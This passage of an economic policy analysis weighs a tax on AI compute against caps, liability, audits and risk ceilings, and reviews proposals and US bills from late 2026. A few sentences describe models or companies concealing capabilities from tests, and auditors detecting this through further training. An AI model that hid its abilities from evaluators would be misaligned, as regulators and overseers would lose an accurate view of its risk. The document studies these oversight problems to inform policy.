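| Developer's response | Capability and customers | Its own safety research | Publicly funded safety research | Total safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
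| Keeps its safety research | 85 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Cuts everything by a tenth | 85.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Ends its safety research | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the developer withdraws its own 5 units, half of the gain disappears. The loss could be worse than the table shows, because a developer's own researchers can study unreleased models that outsiders may not be able to use. An evaluator should therefore judge the tax by the change in total safety research, public and private, rather than by the size of the fund.

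The government could reduce the loss by requiring developers to maintain their own safety share before their staff can receive any of the money, and by choosing projects that companies have little commercial reason to fund. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation sign contracts with leading developers that include compute subsidies for their alignment teams, which work on making models follow human intentions. Such contracts would give researchers access to the newest models, but a company could easily use the subsidies to pay for work already in its budget.

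Earmarking is especially useful during a chip shortage, when a tax alone hardly changes how much compute developers buy. If the government used the revenue to rent chips for safety researchers, it would shift compute to safety work, because those chips would no longer be available for anything else.

Earmarking the revenue may not win enough support for a high rate. France also charged large plants for nitrogen oxides and used the money to subsidize cleaner equipment, but its rate was less than 1 percent of Sweden's.

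### Make safety claims costly to fake

Because safety and capability research overlap, any tax relief for safety work gives companies a reason to relabel capability work as safety, especially if the law defines safety loosely. The credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover eight broad areas, including alignment, data privacy and governance. A company could claim a large credit for work in those areas without making a catastrophe less likely.

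Eyal and Arbel would rely on detailed documentation, industry benchmarks and the tax authority's experience in judging claims for research credits. Tax officials know how to decide whether something is research. It is harder to judge whether the research makes a model safer, and the people best able to do so often work for the company making the claim.

The AI Futures Project proposes that leading companies use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research and publish the results and nearly all the code. At least 70 percent would go to serving outside customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for private capability research. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check these shares, but they wouldn't have to decide whether each project counted as safety research. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the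 benefits with its competitors, because it would have to publish the work.

For Gan's developer, these minimums would raise safety research from 5 units to 25 and cut capability research from 50 to 5. Capability research would slow to about 32 percent of its former pace. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modeling that the published safety work also advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Under that assumption, the pace would be about 45 percent.

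The customer minimum also needs protection against evasion. A company could sell compute to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data and buy the data back, or it could train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to do either.

Companies don't want to reveal the methods behind their best models, so if they have to publish their safety experiments, they may run them on older or simpler systems. The findings may then not apply to the models that matter most. The proposal exempts some material from publication, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and lets researchers ask the auditors for more exemptions. Companies would still have to publish any capability gains. That would remove a company's advantage over its rivals, but the gains would reach foreign developers too.

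The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, so that the damage would be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capability research. The government would raise the minimum toward 25 percent once the published work seemed to be improving safety without advancing capability much. If publication makes the research too irrelevant, the group proposes keeping the work private and having auditors estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The government would then adjust the minimum accordingly.

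A compute tax could exempt only safety research that a company publishes in full. Requiring a company to publish only its findings, as the proposed American credit does, is easier to exploit. The company could spend most of a project on capability, release a short paper about a safety by-product and keep the rest private. Auditors could watch for this by checking how often other laboratories and the company's own capability teams use the published code.

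The Institute for Progress wants the government to identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and to set thresholds for them in advance. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff into safety research, protecting society against misuse, or serving customers and building new applications. The think tank doesn't argue that such a shift is justified yet, but it wants guidelines ready, including how to divide resources between capability and safety research and how to keep companies commercially viable during the shift.

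A tax could follow the same pattern, with a rate of zero until a company crosses the threshold. This would cost little if the danger never appeared. But companies would have a reason to make their models look less capable in tests, and a company that had already leased its chips for years might respond slowly when the tax began. The list of approved uses is also broad enough that a company could qualify by moving all the freed compute to customers, without doing any more safety research. A designer who wants more of that research should set a higher reward for it.

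### When cheaper safety leads to more capability

Even genuine safety research can fail to reduce the danger if it leads developers to take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation, and a simple model shows when it cancels the whole benefit.

A developer chooses how much capability, C, to add after others have done an amount S of safety work. Its chance of avoiding a disaster is

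P = e^(−C/S)

The developer's payoff is zero in a disaster and C + k otherwise, where k is the value of carrying on with no new capability. One more unit of capability raises the payoff without a disaster by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer's best choice is where these proportions are equal, at C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. Substituting C = S − k into the formula gives P = e^(k/S − 1).

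If k is 0, the developer adds capability in step with safety work, and the chance of disaster stays at 63 percent. If k is 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 leads the developer to raise capability (C) from 1 to 3, and the chance of disaster rises from 39 to 53 percent. If C had stayed at 1, the chance would have fallen to 22 percent.

In this model, the gain from safety work is lost when the developer considers its present position no worse than a disaster and only the fear of disaster keeps it from building much more. Safety work does reduce the danger if a shortage of chips, a lack of money or a legal limit holds the developer back instead. Other formulas for P can give a smaller offset, so the model shows what to look for but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

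A tax on capability can provide the missing restraint. In the example, a tax of about 39 percent of what each unit of capability is worth to the developer would keep C at 1 after safety work doubles. A credit for safety research with no tax on capability leaves the developer free to raise capability as much as it likes in response to the added safety. The higher research cap that felipecalerof would give for a good safety case encourages capability further, because it rewards safety with permission to do more capability research. A cash reward would avoid writing that exchange into law.

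Developers who are already racing at full speed have little room to speed up when safety improves, because fear of the risks isn't slowing them. But by late 2026, that fear was slowing some developers. Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to improve the model's alignment, and it might have started the run sooner if that work had been cheaper or quicker.

Early results of a safety subsidy can be misleading, because the new safety methods arrive before developers have built more capable models in response. Developers may also overestimate how well the methods work and build more capable models than they would if they knew the true risk. An evaluator should therefore track what developers train and release after each safety advance, and have outsiders measure how much the advance reduced the danger.

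## Compare the tax with caps, liability and safety rules

A government that wants to restrain capability research can tax it, cap it, make developers pay for the damage they do, or regulate the risk directly. Many economists would reject a compute tax before comparing it with the alternatives, because they think inputs are the wrong thing to tax.

### The case against taxing an input

Diamond and Mirrlees (1971) showed that a government that needs revenue should normally tax what consumers buy, not what firms buy from one another, a result economists call production efficiency. If a firm can do a job with $100 of compute or $110 of labor, a 20 percent compute tax raises the cost of using compute to $120, so the firm switches to labor. The job then uses $110 of resources instead of $100, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished service would have raised money without changing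 how the firm does the job.

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues against taxing compute because it is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax would make all of them more expensive. Data centers are also capital, and he argues that taxing capital that can easily move or expand ends up lowering wages. He warns that the cost compounds along the supply chain, but a tax that the government charges only once compounds very little. If compute is 5 percent of a drug company's costs, a 20 percent tax raises its total costs by about 1 percent. He would rather start by fixing the tax code's existing bias toward machines, which owe no payroll tax.

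The production efficiency result is about taxes meant to raise revenue, and it assumes that production does no harm to outsiders. If the $100 of compute also does $15 of expected harm to other people, the job's total cost is $115 with compute and $110 with labor. A 15 percent tax then leads the firm to choose labor, the cheaper method, so a corrective tax makes production more efficient. A corrective tax also doesn't need to raise much money, so another of Albrecht's complaints, that a compute tax would raise little, doesn't count against it.

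Albrecht's better objection to the corrective argument is that compute may also benefit outsiders. Chip makers learn from experience and other firms copy them, and cheap compute leads to inventions that its suppliers never profit from. The tax should be reduced by the value of these benefits, so if an hour of chip time does $10 of harm and $4 of good that suppliers aren't paid for, the best rate is $6. Albrecht distrusts arguments from outside effects, whether for or against a tax, and concludes only that the case for one isn't obvious. But the benefits he describes come from making chips and using AI, so they are a stronger reason against taxing all chips than against taxing capability research.

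McCluskey defends the tax on other grounds in a reply on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He accepts that it is inefficient, but he fears that AI could replace workers so suddenly that falling tax revenue sets off a government debt crisis. His plan includes a 30 percent value-added tax, a 2 percent land tax and a 35 percent corporate tax, and he would use a temporary compute tax to fill the remaining trillion-dollar gap. A tax that starts suddenly and ends soon falls mostly on chips that already exist, so it works well for raising money in an emergency but does almost nothing to slow research.

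In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) are more willing to tax AI services that people consume than investments that make the economy more productive. Some reforms make sense now, but they warn that others would be counterproductive until AI systems are far more autonomous. Their *Public Finance in the Age of AI* describes a later stage in which autonomous systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources themselves, so taxes on human consumption may no longer raise enough revenue. Taxing the systems then becomes a question of timing, like harvesting a forest. If $100 left with them grows by 8 percent a year, people who discount the future at 3 percent should let it grow, while people who discount it at 10 percent should take it now. This argument is also about revenue and would hold even if the systems were perfectly safe.

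### Prices against quantities

A tax sets the price of compute and lets developers choose the amount, whereas a cap sets the amount. If regulators knew everything, they could reach the same result with either one. Weitzman (1974) asked which instrument does less damage when regulators misjudge what the regulated activity is worth to firms.

Suppose a regulator expects the best amount of capability research to be 40 units. At that point, one more unit is worth $10 million to developers after they pay for the chips, and it does $10 million of harm. The regulator can tax each unit at $10 million or cap research at 40 units. Then every unit turns out to be worth $4 million more to developers than expected.

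| | Best amount | Amount under the tax | Loss from the tax | Loss from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per extra unit rises by $2 million with each unit, value falls by $0.5 million | 41.6 | 48 | $51.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Harm per extra unit rises by $0.5 million with each unit, value falls by $2 million | 41.6 | 42 | $0.2 million | $3.2 million |

In the top row, developers who pay the tax add eight units before the value of another one falls back to $10 million. By then an extra unit does $26 million of harm. In the bottom row, they add only two units, because cutting back is expensive and expanding isn't worth much. Weitzman's general formula is:

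advantage of the tax = σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ is the typical size of the misjudgment, c is how steeply the value of an extra unit falls, and b is how steeply the harm from an extra unit rises. With σ = 4, the formula gives −$48 million for the top row and +$3 million for the bottom row. A cap is better when b is larger than c, and a tax is better when c is larger.

Catastrophic risk can fit the top row, since a model might become dangerous at some level of capability, but uncertainty about where that level lies favors a tax. If regulators knew that a disaster costing $200 million would happen as soon as research passed 41 units, they should cap it there. If they know only that the danger point lies somewhere between 30 and 50 units, with every point equally likely, each extra unit in that range adds a twentieth of $200 million, or $10 million, to the expected harm. Expected harm then rises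 steadily across the range instead of jumping at one point, so a tax of $10 million per unit is right however much developers value compute.

Capability also accumulates over years, so the harm from an extra unit of compute may depend little on how much is used in any one year. Economists make the same argument for taxing carbon, because warming depends on the total carbon that has built up in the atmosphere.

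The case for a cap is stronger if compute becomes most valuable to developers just when it becomes most dangerous, which could happen as AI takes over AI research. If an extra unit in the bottom row also does $4 million more harm than expected, the best amount stays at 40 units, so the cap loses nothing and the tax loses $5 million. A cap also works during a chip shortage, when a tax mainly reduces sellers' profits. These points suggest using a tax while no one knows how close the danger is, and a cap once evaluators can identify a dangerous level or AI is clearly speeding up its own development. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the speed-up has begun.

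### Tradable permits for compute

Cap-and-trade limits the total amount of compute and lets companies buy and sell shares of it. Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system for AI, though they want to improve efficiency and help small companies compete, not improve safety.

Two common ways to hand out free compute permits are grandfathering and benchmarking. Under grandfathering, each company gets permits for a fixed fraction of its past use. If the fraction is 0.9, developers that used 60 and 40 units get permits for 54 and 36. The largest past users get the most permits, and a company that expects the scheme has a reason to use more compute before it starts. Under benchmarking, a company gets permits in proportion to its output, at a standard rate per unit. This rewards efficiency, but the total number of permits can keep growing if the government doesn't limit output.

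Trading permits also causes a safety problem, because the danger of a unit of compute depends on who uses it, and the highest bidder may be the developer in the greatest hurry. Carbon regulators needn't care who buys a permit, since a ton of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that is sincerely more optimistic about risk than its regulator. Suppose a model would earn $100 million but might do $10 billion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 2 percent, for an expected loss of $200 million, while the developer puts it at 0.5 percent, or $50 million. If the law makes the developer pay for the damage afterward, the developer expects to gain $50 million and releases the model.

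Limited liability makes matters worse. A company worth $1 billion can't pay more than that, so even one that shared the regulator's estimate would expect to pay only $20 million.

An upfront tax of $200 million would stop the release whatever the developer believed. In the paper's model, upfront taxes work poorly at an earlier stage, when a developer can test its product on a limited number of users to learn how harmful it is. Optimists and pessimists who pay the same tax choose tests of different sizes, and the regulator can't set a separate rate for each because developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. A limit on the number of test users avoids this problem. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so all of them test up to the limit. The regulator then uses the results to approve the product or withdraw it.

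The finding against taxes applies to a constant charge per user. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could match their rule if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right number of users, but such a tax would in effect be a rule. Their advice has also changed since the first version of the paper, in which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that mandatory testing or regulatory approval fell short of the best outcome, and that testing combined with liability came close to it.

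Developers' optimism about risk weakens a compute tax less than it weakens liability, because optimists and pessimists pay the same price for a chip. But the model is about products that harm people through their users, and approval before release comes too late to address the danger from unreleased AI systems.

### Punish unsafe conduct or reward safe conduct

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties with rewards in a simulated race. Safe developers move at speed 1 and give up some of their payoff each round. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed, s, but with probability p a disaster wipes out all their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

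If all developers are unsafe, the group reaches the prize s times as fast but keeps it with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/s, but developers choose it without an incentive only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, these cutoffs are 33 and 78 percent, and between them developers take risks that leave the group worse off.

In that middle range, slowing down unsafe developers usually works at least as well as speeding up safe ones. Rewards work better only when they are expensive to give but add much more speed than they cost. When the risk is below 33 percent, effective punishment discourages risk-taking that would benefit the group, but rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk is unknown and penalties once it is clearly high.

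In this race, the incentives come from other developers, not a government, and a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If it also hurt everyone else, a narrower range of risks would be worth taking, and the main argument against penalties would weaken. The two cutoffs depend only on s. A flat compute tax that slowed safe and unsafe development by the same proportion would leave s unchanged, so it would not help make safety the winning choice.

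*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* compares fines with subsidies for businesses that build on one provider's AI model. The amount of safety training that such a business wants grows with

(cost of accidents / cost of safety training)^(1/(1 + β))

β is how quickly accidents become rarer as safety training increases. Doubling the cost of accidents through fines therefore has the same effect as a subsidy that halves the cost of training. If β is 1, either one increases training by 41 percent and makes accidents 29 percent rarer.

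Fines and mandatory audits reduce profits, and if they are too strict, the provider may leave the market. Subsidies raise profits but cost the government money. If businesses already add their own training, subsidizing them increases the total amount of training. Otherwise, the subsidy should go to the provider. The paper suggests that taxes on the companies involved could pay for part of the provider's subsidy, because those companies would all benefit from a safer model. It assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risk, so its results apply to bad advice and toxic answers, not to a loss of control.

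### What regulators have to observe

Officials can count chips, but rules that come closer to the harm require them to see more.

| Measure | What the regulator has to observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Chips or chip time | What the chips are doing |
| Compute cap | All the compute each developer owns or rents | More efficient algorithms |
| Liability | The damage, and which model caused it | Damage too large for anyone to pay for |
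| Safety audit | Safety procedures and test results | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
| Limit on capability growth | The abilities of all models, including unreleased ones | Models that hide what they can do |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | All of the above, plus a forecast of what could go wrong | Mistakes and bias in the forecast |

Liability needs the least monitoring beforehand, but it can't make anyone pay for a disaster that destroys the company or the courts. Bornstein and Bedi mention a partial remedy, in which developers pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety problems within a set period. The government would already hold the money if something went wrong, but only as much as the company could afford to deposit.

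How well audits work depends on the auditor's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If the center misses its deadline, the developer can release the model, so an understaffed center would let models through unchecked, leaving liability for severe harm as the remaining safeguard. The institute thinks that with only about five leading developers to evaluate, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

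A ceiling on assessed risk targets danger directly. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, outside assessors with the same access as employees would forecast each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would average their estimates. A company could stay under the ceiling by withdrawing a model that misbehaved or by using a safer but less efficient design. Withdrawing the model would not lower the company's compute tax, and using the less efficient design would raise it.

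The group suggests limiting the chance of disaster to roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At exactly that rate, their combined risk would reach the group's target of 40 percent in about 17 months, which is less time than development takes at full speed in its example. If the rules stretched development to 30 months, the limit would have to be nearer 0.6 percent a month to meet the target. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

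Nobody can measure a 1 percent risk of this kind, so the ceiling depends on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project considers compute rules less vulnerable to both problems, because cheating on them is easier to prove. The ceiling also rewards low risk in the near term, which may do little for research whose benefits come years later.

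### Bills in Congress

In early December 2026, three bills to regulate the most advanced models were before Congress, but no compute tax aimed at catastrophic risk was. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would not override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

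| Bill | Main sponsors | Distinctive power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. It would add less to the voluntary White House accord than the other two.

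The SAFE AI Act comes closest to doing what a compute tax is meant to do. It would let the government require limits on the pace of capability growth, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An advantage of limiting capability rather than taxing compute is that developers can't escape the limit with better algorithms, because progress counts whether it comes from chips or ideas. But regulators would need a reliable measure of capability, and companies could hide what their models can do. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks and checking whether hidden ability appeared.

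Developers are trying to shape the thresholds. A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates objected that this would make dangerous models harder to stop, and the company promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Any such threshold also has to specify how likely the damage must be. For example, a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people means 1,000 expected deaths, even though the most likely outcome is that nobody dies.

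Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect before July 2028. A tax could be quicker. Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to file taxes and the government knows how to audit them. Congress can also pass a tax by simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Reconciliation is meant for measures that change revenue or spending, so Congress could use it for a compute tax but probably not for a licensing system or a ceiling on risk.
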